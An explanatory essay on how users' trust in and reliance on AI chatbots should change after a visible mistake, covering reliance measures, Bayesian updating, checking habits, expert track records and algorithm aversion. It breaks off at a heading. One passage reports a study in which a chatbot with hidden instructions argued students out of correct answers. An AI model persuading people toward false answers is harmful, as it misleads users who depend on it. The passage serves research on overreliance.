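# How trust in an AI advisor should change after a visible mistake

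## What do trust, reliance and a visible mistake mean?

Many people now take advice from AI systems, mostly from chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language). Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and a quarter or fewer use them for medical advice. Some of the answers are wrong, and psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how people react when they notice a wrong answer and whether that reaction makes sense given what they can learn from the mistake.

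A lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents, look up the first citation and find that no such case exists. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a court brief whose writers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyer in our example has caught the error in time, and has a second question about the deadline for an appeal.

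Trust is the lawyer's expectation that the chatbot's next answer will be right or helpful. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what the lawyer does with that answer, whether following it, giving it some weight, checking it or ignoring it. A visible mistake is a wrong answer that the user recognises as wrong, like the false citation.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

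The lawyer may trust the chatbot much less but still rely on its answer about the deadline, because it is late and the court office has closed. The lawyer may also stop using the chatbot without trusting it any less, because a colleague who knows the rules has come back from leave. Ibrahim and colleagues list several such influences on reliance that have little to do with trust, including saving time and reducing workload.

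Students in an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less.

According to the polling firm YouGov, 35% of US adults use AI at least weekly and another 28% use it less often, but only 5% trust it "a lot" to provide information or recommendations, and 26% trust it "somewhat". Even if everyone who trusts AI also uses it, about a third of all adults use it but do not say they trust it.

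In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more did follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire can therefore help predict what people will do after a mistake, but only weakly, and a drop in a trust rating does not by itself show that anyone has changed their behaviour.

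### How experiments measure reliance

To measure how advice affects a decision, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, the participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used this kind of sequence.

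Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, an AI estimates 600,000, and the person settles on 450,000. The person has moved 50,000 of the 200,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the person then sees the AI get the population of a well-known city badly wrong, and moves only 20,000 out of 200,000 on the next question, the weight has fallen to 0.1.

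The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a guess of 400,000 and advice of 401,000, someone who goes up to 405,000 gets a weight of 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in a common way. Its summary drops rounds in which the advice and first estimate differ by less than five units, then sets any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. As a result, a person who moves away from the advice, which is a conceivable response to an advisor who has just blundered, gets the same 0 as a person who ignored it. Averaging also hides differences between people, since a mean weight of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone goes halfway or from one in which half the people adopt the advice and the other half ignore it.

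Many questions, such as whether a cited case exists, have only two possible answers. For these, experimenters often use the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions in which the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the two disagreed at first. Someone who disagrees with an AI on 20 questions and switches to its answer on 12 has a switch fraction of 0.6. The simpler agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, so it also counts cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway.

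A third measure is yes-or-no delegation, in which the user decides whether to hand the question to the AI at all, often before seeing any answer. A user who hasn't seen an answer has to decide largely on the basis of what they already expect of the AI, so delegation is closer to trust than the other measures are. Even so, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) treats what people report believing about an AI separately from whether they delegate to it, and examines how the two are related.

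All these measures can rise or fall after a mistake, but few experiments have followed them over time. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies score each interaction separately and leave how reliance develops largely unexplored.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction measures whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, as far as the user can tell the two apart. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a task that one ought not to delegate as over-reliance, and stress that the word describes conduct, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, even if the programmer is sceptical of chatbots in general.

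It is easy to mistake heavy use of a good system for appropriate reliance. Imagine an AI that answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user who follows it every time:

| | User follows the advice | User sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (90)** | Appropriate reliance: 90 | Under-reliance: 0 |
| **Advice is wrong (10)** | Over-reliance: 10 | Appropriate reliance: 0 |

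This user gets 90 answers right, quite possibly more than they would have alone. But they followed all ten wrong answers, and would have done the same with an AI that was wrong half the time. Raees and Papangelis call this merely complying with the system. Suppose a second, more suspicious user catches seven of the ten wrong answers but also rejects five correct ones. This second user follows the AI less often (88 times instead of 100) and gets 92 answers right.

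Recording a participant's answer before they see the advice lets researchers measure reliance more precisely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) considers only cases in which the user and the AI disagree and one of them is right. From these cases, researchers calculate how often users who started out wrong switch to the correct advice, and how often users who started out right keep their answer. Both rates matter after a visible mistake, because a user who becomes warier of all advice will reject more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

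People seem to find it hard to resist wrong AI advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode it in only about four cases out of ten, whether or not the advice came with an explanation.

Numerical advice is harder to divide into right and wrong, because a wrong figure can still be close. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested interventions on people taking chatbot advice, allows that relying on incorrect advice can be good if the chatbot's figure is closer to the correct answer than the user's own.

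*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a serious objection to grading reliance by how things turned out. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, so the person should obviously go with the AI when unsure. Yet on the rare occasion when the AI errs, that sensible choice counts as over-reliance in the table above. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate whenever one can expect it to do better than oneself. This is surely correct for a single decision, and it is the reason for the proviso about what the user can tell apart. A person with no means of spotting the bad answer has not misjudged anything. The lawyer is in a different position, because looking up the citation would take only a minute.

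Appropriate reliance does not guarantee good results either. In another of Fok's examples, an AI classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let two people tell perfectly when it is right. Both follow it whenever it is right and otherwise decide for themselves. One person's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and the other's rises from 50% to 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, and their results differ mostly because one knew more to begin with.

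### Mistakes made and mistakes seen

The ten wrong answers in the table are mistakes the AI made, but the user usually sees fewer. To see a mistake, the user must recognise it on reading, check the answer, or learn later how things turned out. A false citation is easy to check, and so is a wrong dosage if the user still has the medicine's leaflet. Advice on a career or an investment may take years to prove bad, and even then the outcome may have other causes.

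*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot's mistakes had a detectable effect on students' later reliance on it only when the students were shown the right answers. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer for some students and always for the wrong one for others. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident in. Among students who saw the right answer after every conversation, 67% gave in to the chatbot that had been right four times, and 21% to the one that had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the right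 answers, 38% gave in to the first and 48% to the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

The errors may still have affected opinions of the chatbot. In an earlier experiment in the series, which also did not show students the right answers, students rated how often the chatbot had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-right chatbot averaged 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet on the final question 90% and 89% of the students, respectively, adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were faintly aware of the errors, but not enough to act on them, or that the ratings may simply reflect how often each student had gone along with the chatbot. Either way, a survey would have found a difference that did not appear in the students' behaviour.

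Knowing the subject partly protects people from a chatbot's wrong advice. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a chatbot talks people out of a correct answer 82% of the time when they are 50% sure of it, and 60% of the time when they are 90% sure. This makes it hard to judge an AI by its errors, since people mostly ask about things they do not know, where they are least able to spot a mistake.

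It is harder to tell whether users notice mistakes in everyday conversations than in experiments. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged about 63,000 as containing some failure, a category that includes missing the user's purpose as well as getting facts wrong. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may still have noticed, since most of the conversations were a single question and answer, and a user who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves no trace. In longer conversations, the share without a sign fell to 50%. When newer models answered 2,000 of the old questions, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, though no user was present to react. Open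 complaints were most characteristic of software development, where users are often experts and errors in code tend to show up when it runs.

Checking would reveal more mistakes, but many people seldom do it. In a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 30% of respondents said they regularly check chatbot answers, 35% only sometimes and 36% rarely or never. Nearly nine in ten said the responsibility was fully or mostly their own. F-Secure sells protection against online risks, so it has some interest in the finding, but people are more likely to overstate how often they check than to understate it.

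A user's checking habits also affect how accurately the mistakes they find reflect an AI's error rate. Suppose that 10 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks 20 of them at random. The user can expect to find two errors, which matches the true rate of 10%. But if they think back over everything they have asked, it will feel like two errors in 100, a fifth of the true rate. If the user checked only the answers that looked odd, two in 20 probably overstates the error rate. How much a single mistake should lower a user's estimate of an AI's reliability therefore depends partly on how the user found it.

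## How much should one mistake lower your estimate of an AI?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often an advisor is in fact right on the kind of question at hand. To reach it, a user has to start from some estimate and revise it as answers prove right or wrong. Statisticians have a standard rule for doing this:

new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the old estimate of the chance that an answer is right, c is the number of right answers the user has seen since, and f is the number of wrong ones. S is the prior strength, the number of past observations the old estimate counts as.

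Before looking up the false citation, the lawyer may have thought the chatbot got 90% of legal questions right. They may have been about as sure of this as if they had checked ten answers and found nine correct, which makes S 10. The false citation makes it nine right out of eleven, which lowers the estimate to 82%. If the lawyer's opinion had rested on a hundred checked answers, the false citation would make it 90 right out of 101, and the estimate would fall only to 89%.

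In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) described prior strength as the "stickiness" of a belief and measured it with two what-if questions. They asked participants how accurate they would think an AI was if its next answer were correct, and if it were incorrect. Under the rule, the two estimates differ by 1 / (S + 1). If a person would go up to 91% after a right answer and down to 82% after a wrong one, the difference is 0.09, so S is about 10.

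Not everyone's replies fit the rule. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same data, used participants' own replies in 440 of 720 cases and assumed an S of 10 in another 216. It also tried values of 5 and 20. One mistake lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.75 if S is 5 and to 0.86 if S is 20, so judging whether a user has overreacted requires some idea of how much that user had seen before.

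Only answers that the user knows to be right or wrong add to S. A lawyer who has asked a chatbot 500 questions and checked ten of the answers has about ten observations, plus whatever evidence colleagues' reports and published tests add. Heavy users may well overestimate how much evidence they have.

A wrong answer also moves the estimate further than a right one. With p at 0.90 and S at 10, the mistake costs 8.2 percentage points, while a right answer would have added 0.9. It takes nine right answers to undo the damage, whatever S is. People who give one mistake more weight than one success are therefore not necessarily being unfair, since a mistake from a good advisor is rarer and more informative. The order makes no difference: nine right answers and one wrong one lead to the same estimate whether the mistake came first or last. (Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues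 moved only about half as far as the rule prescribes.)

### Was the mistake to be expected?

Many users start with a figure from someone else, such as a developer's claim that its model is 90% accurate. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, applies the same rule to this case and treats the claim as equivalent to some number of observed answers. An AI that is right 90% of the time will make at least one mistake in ten answers about 65% of the time. If a user who starts at 90% sees nine right answers and one wrong one, the estimate after all ten is still exactly 90%, so it would be an error to lower it for the mistake without also counting the nine right answers.

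An AI that is right 99% of the time makes a mistake within ten answers only about 10% of the time, so an early mistake is stronger evidence against the developer's claim. With S at 10, one mistake lowers an estimate of 0.99 to 0.90 and an estimate of 0.90 to 0.82. The two drops are similar in percentage points, but the first raises the expected number of wrong answers in the next hundred from one to ten, while the second raises it from ten to 18.

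Trattner notes that a warning about an AI's mistakes affects people less the longer they go without seeing one, and that the effect fades faster if they gave the warning little weight at first. If someone is warned of a 10% error rate, they might give that warning as much weight as 20 observed answers. After then seeing 50 right answers in a row, they should put the AI's accuracy at about 97%.

### When a sharp drop is rational

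Suppose the lawyer's firm has bought a research tool that comes in two editions. The database edition looks up cases and is right 95% of the time, and the memory edition answers without looking anything up and is right 60% of the time. The lawyer is 90% sure the firm bought the database edition, and then the tool makes a mistake.

Before the mistake, the lawyer's odds on the database edition were 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The memory edition gets 40% of its answers wrong and the database edition 5%, so the memory edition is eight times as likely to give a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore lowers the odds to 9 to 8, a probability of about 53%.

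The estimate also recovers quickly. The database edition is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, times as likely as the other edition to give a right answer. Four right answers in a row would bring the probability to 88%. Five would multiply the odds by almost ten and bring the probability to 92%, slightly above where it started.

The lawyer's estimate that the next answer will be right follows from these probabilities. The table compares it with the estimate from the counting rule, with p at 0.90 and S at 10:

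| What the lawyer has seen | Counting rule | Two editions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 92% |
| One mistake | 82% | 79% |
| One mistake, then five right answers | 88% | 92% |
| Two mistakes | 75% | 64% |
| Ten mistakes | 45% | 60% |

The estimates differ because the lawyer starts with different assumptions in each case about how accurate the AI could be. Under the counting rule, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, and each answer shifts the lawyer's belief slightly towards neighbouring values. If there are only two editions, the accuracy must be either 60% or 95%, and a few answers are enough to tell which. The estimate then can't fall below 60%, even after ten mistakes in a row, when a sensible person would have begun to suspect that neither figure was right.

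That suspicion matters because a sharp drop is only as reasonable as the belief behind it. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the lawyer will see about four right answers for every wrong one. Each such set of five answers multiplies the odds on the database edition by about 0.8, so the lawyer will eventually become almost certain that the tool is right 60% of the time. The counting rule would have led to the correct figure of 80%.

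It makes sense to think of two kinds of advisor when accuracy depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact, such as whether the chatbot searched the web or received the whole of a long document. The type of mistake can then matter more than the number of mistakes. Suppose a legal chatbot has one edition that uses a database and invents a case in one answer out of a thousand, and another that relies on memory and invents a case in one out of ten. If you are 90% sure you have the database edition, a single invented case should lower that to 8%. A misspelt name should leave it at 90% if both editions misspell names equally often.

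### Freak errors, repeatable faults and replaced models

The counting rule is sound only if every answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Some chatbot errors come close to this, because the program picks its words partly at random and can get a question wrong once and right the next time. Other errors are repeatable. Suppose a chatbot always fails to extend deadlines for court holidays, such deadlines make up a tenth of a lawyer's questions, and it gets everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Once the lawyer sees what the wrong answers have in common, the estimated accuracy should fall to almost zero for deadlines with holidays and rise to nearly 100% for other questions, so the mistakes have made the chatbot more useful to the lawyer. If the lawyer sees the mistakes but not the pattern, the best estimate for every question is still 90%.

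Asking the same question again in a new conversation helps distinguish a random error from a persistent fault. Suppose the lawyer thinks the two are equally likely, and that a random error would recur one time in ten while a persistent fault would always recur. If the same error returns, the probability of a persistent fault rises to 91%. The lawyer should still count this as one mistake in the counting rule, because asking the same question five times gives hardly any evidence about the AI's answers to other questions.

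Developers also replace their models, often several times a year, and the old model's mistakes and successes are both weaker evidence about the new one. The two models can differ greatly, as they did when Potts and Sudhof put old questions to newer models. A user who had built up a prior strength of 100 might reasonably keep only 10 of it after a replacement. If the new model then makes a mistake early on, the estimate should fall from 0.90 to 0.82. The same mistake by the old model would have lowered it only to 0.89.

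Users do not always know when a model has changed. One way to allow for this is to give recent answers more weight, with a rule that Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, includes among several ways of learning from experience:

new estimate = (1 − b) × old estimate + b × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the weight of the latest answer. With b at 0.1, a mistake lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.81, however long the record behind it. The counting rule would give the same result if S were capped at nine. The drawback is that the estimate never settles, even if the model stays the same for years.

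### Mistakes found by checking suspicious answers

So far the lawyer has learned of mistakes as if from a random sample of the chatbot's answers, but real users choose what to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when they are suspicious may not check when errors are hard to spot.

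People seem to notice mostly the mistakes that look bad. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked users about hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers. Nearly all the users were in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. About two thirds had met a hallucination, and more than half of these said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. Another 14% of users did not know whether they had met one.

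To see what this does to an estimate, take an AI that gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. Twenty answers look odd, and six of those are wrong. The other 80 look fine, and four of those are wrong. A user checks the 20 odd ones and finds the six errors:

- If the user goes by the checked answers alone, 14 of 20 were right, and the AI seems to be 70% accurate.
- If the user assumes that every unchecked answer was right, 94 of 100 were, and the AI seems to be 94% accurate.

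The true figure is 90%. The counting rule does not help, because it only adds up what the user puts in. The user has learned that this AI's odd-looking answers are wrong about 30% of the time, which is useful when the next one appears, but has learned nothing about its other answers.

The remedy is to also check a few answers that look fine, chosen at random. If the user checks 20 of the 80 that look fine, they can expect to find one error, a rate of 5%. Since a fifth of all answers look odd and four fifths look fine, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. This estimate is rough, because the user could easily find no errors or two in a sample of 20.

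A mistake can also change how much evidence a user collects afterwards. People who avoid something after a bad result never find out that they judged it too harshly. If they judge it too kindly, they keep using it and soon correct their estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and Denrell shows that it persists even when people use the disappointing option less instead of avoiding it entirely. In Denrell's example, a learner makes two observations, then ten more if their average is good but only one more if it is bad.

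In this example, an AI is right 90% of the time. Users who see a mistake in its first two answers look at one more answer and then give up, while the others look at ten more. Each user estimates the AI's accuracy by dividing the number of right answers by the number seen. Users who first saw one right and one wrong answer end up with an average estimate of 63%, which would have been 83% if they had looked at ten more answers instead of one. The average estimate across all users is 86%, four points too low, even though no user made an error of reasoning.

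The Bayesian rule does not entirely fix this. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners who take larger samples after good experiences are right on average, but that when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), more than half of them end up with estimates below the expected value they started from.

Whether this effect applies to an AI's users depends on what they do after a mistake. Some stop using the AI, while others keep using it and check more of its answers, as in Trattner's model, where people check more the less reliable they think the AI is. Checking more after a mistake reverses the bias. If users in the example look up ten more answers after an early mistake but only one more after a clean start, their average estimate is 94%, because those with a lucky start stop checking too soon to find mistakes that would lower their estimate. One respondent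 quoted by Kelley and colleagues described checking results at first and then becoming more trusting with extended use. That is reasonable if the respondent checked many randomly chosen results early on, but much less so if they checked only a few.

### A worse advisor may still be the best one available

Lowering the estimate from 0.90 to 0.82 changes whom the lawyer should rely on only if the best alternative's accuracy falls between those two numbers. If the only alternative is the lawyer's own memory for deadlines, which is right 70% of the time, the chatbot is still the better choice after the mistake. If a colleague is right 85% of the time, the lawyer should now ask the colleague instead.

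In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether the person shown was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their first judgments were right 61% of the time, and the AI's recommendations were right 76% of the time. Anyone who had to choose between the two, knowing only these rates, should have followed the AI, even though it was wrong about almost one photograph in four. With a prior strength of 20, it would take five mistakes in a row to lower the estimate of the AI's accuracy from 76% to below 61%.

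The comparison requires an estimate of one's own accuracy, and few people keep a tally of their own mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on an AI appropriately. The same sampling problems also apply to judging oneself. A lawyer who never looks up the deadlines they feel sure of will not learn how often they are wrong about them. According to a long-standing view in human–computer interaction, people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' decisions to delegate depended mainly on what they believed about the AI's accuracy, and less on self-confidence.

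There is evidence that people lose accuracy by overriding better advisors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In that second group of studies, people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers, including its mistakes.

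Berger and colleagues suspect that the participants had little chance to learn whom to follow. Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions in which people found out the correct answers. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the other conditions they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither difference was clearly different from zero. No study varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Still, people probably can't choose well between themselves and an AI if they never learn which of them was right.

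The choice of advisor can reasonably depend on more than accuracy. An advisor whose rare mistakes are disastrous may be worse than one that makes frequent but harmless mistakes, and a doubtful answer that the user can check in a minute may be worth more than a better one that nobody can check. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) adds the user's reputation. In its economic model, relying on an algorithm gives others reason to doubt a worker's ability, so workers sometimes override the algorithm even when their own information is less accurate. This is rational for the worker, but it makes the work worse. For example, a junior lawyer who drops a chatbot after one false citation may have estimated its accuracy correctly but not want to be known for passing on what it writes.

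### Limits of the Bayesian standard

The counting rule and the calculation with two editions both apply Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They give different answers because Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under each possibility, and people who use an AI seldom know how its errors arise.

Kovach and colleagues consider a person who has an opinion on a yes-or-no question and revises it after hearing an AI's recommendation. They show that if nothing is known about how the AI arrives at its recommendations, any revision is consistent with Bayes' rule, as long as the person was not completely certain to begin with. The person only needs to have held beliefs about the AI that would justify the revision. The same problem arises in judging a reaction to a mistake. A lawyer who stays at 89% after the false citation and one who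 falls to 20% can both defend their estimates by describing what they believed about the chatbot.

The what-if questions are a partial answer, because they commit people to their assumptions in advance. Someone who starts at 90%, says one mistake would lower their estimate to 20%, and then lowers it to 20% after a mistake has been consistent. But their answer implies a prior worth less than a third of one observation, which is too little evidence to justify starting at 90%. Consistency is therefore only a minimum requirement, and the assumptions themselves can be criticized, for instance by comparing them with how past versions of the AI have behaved.

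The exception to the argument by Kovach and colleagues is complete certainty, because Bayes' rule can never change a probability of 0 or 1. If the lawyer had been 100% sure that the firm had bought the database edition, no number of mistakes would have changed that belief. The practical lesson is to allow, before the first mistake, for the possibility that the AI is much worse than it seems.

An AI's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of question. An AI that is right 90% of the time may be right 99% of the time on routine deadlines and 40% on unusual ones, and a user who keeps one estimate for both will trust it too little on the routine ones and too much on the unusual ones. Kovach and colleagues suggest that users may need to know how informative the AI is on the case in front of them, and how much its judgments depend on the same clues as their own. If the lawyer and the chatbot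 go wrong on the same unusual deadlines, their agreement is poor evidence that the date is right. Keeping a separate estimate for each kind of question leaves the user with fewer observations of each, and there is no general rule for how much a mistake on one kind should lower the estimate for another.

### When is a track record a reason to defer?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He thought the experts' track records might be the best evidence, better than their financial interests or the number of other experts on each side. But someone who knows too little to judge an expert's present answer would seem to know too little to judge the earlier ones.

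Goldman's solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to verify it easily at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, the lawyer may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's filing date is correct until the court accepts or rejects the filing. If an advisor keeps giving answers that laypeople can't check at the time but later find to be correct, they have good reason to think it has a method they lack, even if they never learn what it is.

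Goldman adds that many such questions have a vast number of possible answers. A doctor who picks a drug that works has chosen it from tens of thousands, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The counting rule doesn't account for this. Someone who guesses will get five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time, but would almost never name the one correct precedent out of thousands. An AI that picks correctly from thousands of possible answers has done more to earn deference than one with the same number of successes on yes-or-no questions.

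Goldman concedes that laypeople seldom have such records. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the expert witnesses. Users of an AI have one advantage, since they can ask it as many test questions as they like. The lawyer could ask about deadlines from closed cases, where the right answers are on file, although well-known cases may be in a chatbot's training data, and it may do better on those than on new ones.

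Other philosophers, such as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, ask for less. As Goldman discusses, they hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them, without any evidence of reliability, unless they have stronger reasons not to. It is debatable whether this extends to a machine, but if it does, a visible mistake is an obvious candidate for such a reason. The principle does not settle how much one mistake should count. Goldman's example against relying on the principle alone is a better guide. A person sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears somebody describe the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the descriptions until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Even if the speaker has said nothing false, the listener no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions, having discovered that the speaker had no way of knowing.

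Some mistakes amount to a discovery of this kind. If the chatbot misreads a real judgment, the lawyer learns that it sometimes misreads judgments. But if it cites a case that does not exist, the lawyer has reason to think it produced the citation without looking anything up, and so to doubt its other citations, including those that happened to be correct. The same reasoning explains the sharp drop in the example with two editions.

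Even a complete and accurate record can mislead. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin, makes predictions, and can see how well everyone else has predicted so far. When the simulated scientists adopted some of the views of those with the best records, their beliefs became less accurate than when they relied on their own tosses, and the community became worse at recognising its most accurate members, because they had settled too early on the opinions of a few. The simulation is about scientists who learn from each other, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but a similar problem arises when everyone in an office relies on the same chatbot because it did well in its first weeks. A colleague who agrees with the chatbot then no longer provides an independent check.

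Huang also mentions that top scientists may have poor records because they take on the hardest questions, a simpler distortion that the simulation leaves out. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a colleague gets 90% and 50%. The lawyer takes 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones to the chatbot, and 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones to the colleague. The chatbot answers 67 correctly and the colleague 82, although the chatbot is better at both kinds. Since people tend to ask an AI about things they do not know, those who compare its mistakes with their own record on familiar questions will often underrate it for the same reason.

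## Do people forgive a person but abandon an AI?

A lawyer who drops a chatbot after one false citation may go on asking a colleague who is wrong just as often. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence. Its experiments used statistical formulas that made forecasts from a few facts. These formulas had little in common with a chatbot, but much of the later research on how people react to an AI's mistakes builds on the experiments.

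### Betting on a model or a human

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. In three, participants acted as business school admissions officers, reading the application details of real former students and forecasting each student's performance as a percentile of the class. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts, and they told participants it was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

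In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, one made forecasts and saw how they turned out, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. In the first experiment, the bonus was a dollar for each of ten new forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. The human was usually the participant, but in the last experiment it was someone who had taken part in the first. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both forecasters and the researchers varied how the bonus worked.

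People's average error was always larger than the model's, by 15 to 29% for students and 90 to 97% for states. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts bet on it less often than those who had not. Seeing the human's less accurate forecasts made no significant difference. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model make the smaller average error. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even these people bet on the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

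In the first experiment, people who had seen only the model's forecasts were also less confident in the model than the control group, averaging 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.04. People who had seen only their own results averaged 2.47 for confidence in their own forecasts, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance.

The largest experiment had 1,036 participants, who ranked states. *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of online course notes, reanalyses its data and lists how many people in each group chose the model. The table combines those counts with the confidence ratings from the original paper:

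| What participants had seen | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

### Lower confidence was partly deserved

A lower opinion of the model can be justified, because seeing it err made people's trust better calibrated. The control group had only read the researchers' flattering description of the model, and expected too much of it. In the first experiment, they thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts said 28%. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right,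 and people who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. The model ranked six correctly.

Participants also overrated themselves, and they were slower to correct this than their overestimate of the model. In the first experiment, the control group thought their own forecasts would come within five percentiles 37% of the time, and people who had seen only their own results thought 27%, when the true figure was about 14%. Seeing their own results reduced people's overestimate of themselves by roughly two fifths, while seeing the model's results reduced their overestimate of the model by almost two thirds. On these figures, people forgave themselves mainly because they learned less from their own mistakes than from the model's.

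Betting on the worse forecaster is a clearer error than losing confidence in the model, because the right bet depends only on which forecaster is better. People in the bottom row of the table still had more confidence in the model than in themselves, and they expected it to get about 16 states exactly right, compared with nine for themselves, but 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would use it.

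Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants little. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, and some people may happily pay 40 cents to back their own judgment. But pride can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err also put people off it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. In that experiment, people were somewhat more forgiving of the human. Confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 in the control group to 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger's forecasts. The corresponding fall for the model was from 3.30 to 2.86, although the stranger's errors were larger.

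The 83% who saw the model do better is an average over all five experiments. In the first, it was 61 out of 90, or 68%. About a third of that group had therefore done at least as well as the model over 15 practice forecasts, which gave them some reason to trust their own judgment.

### How well has the result held up?

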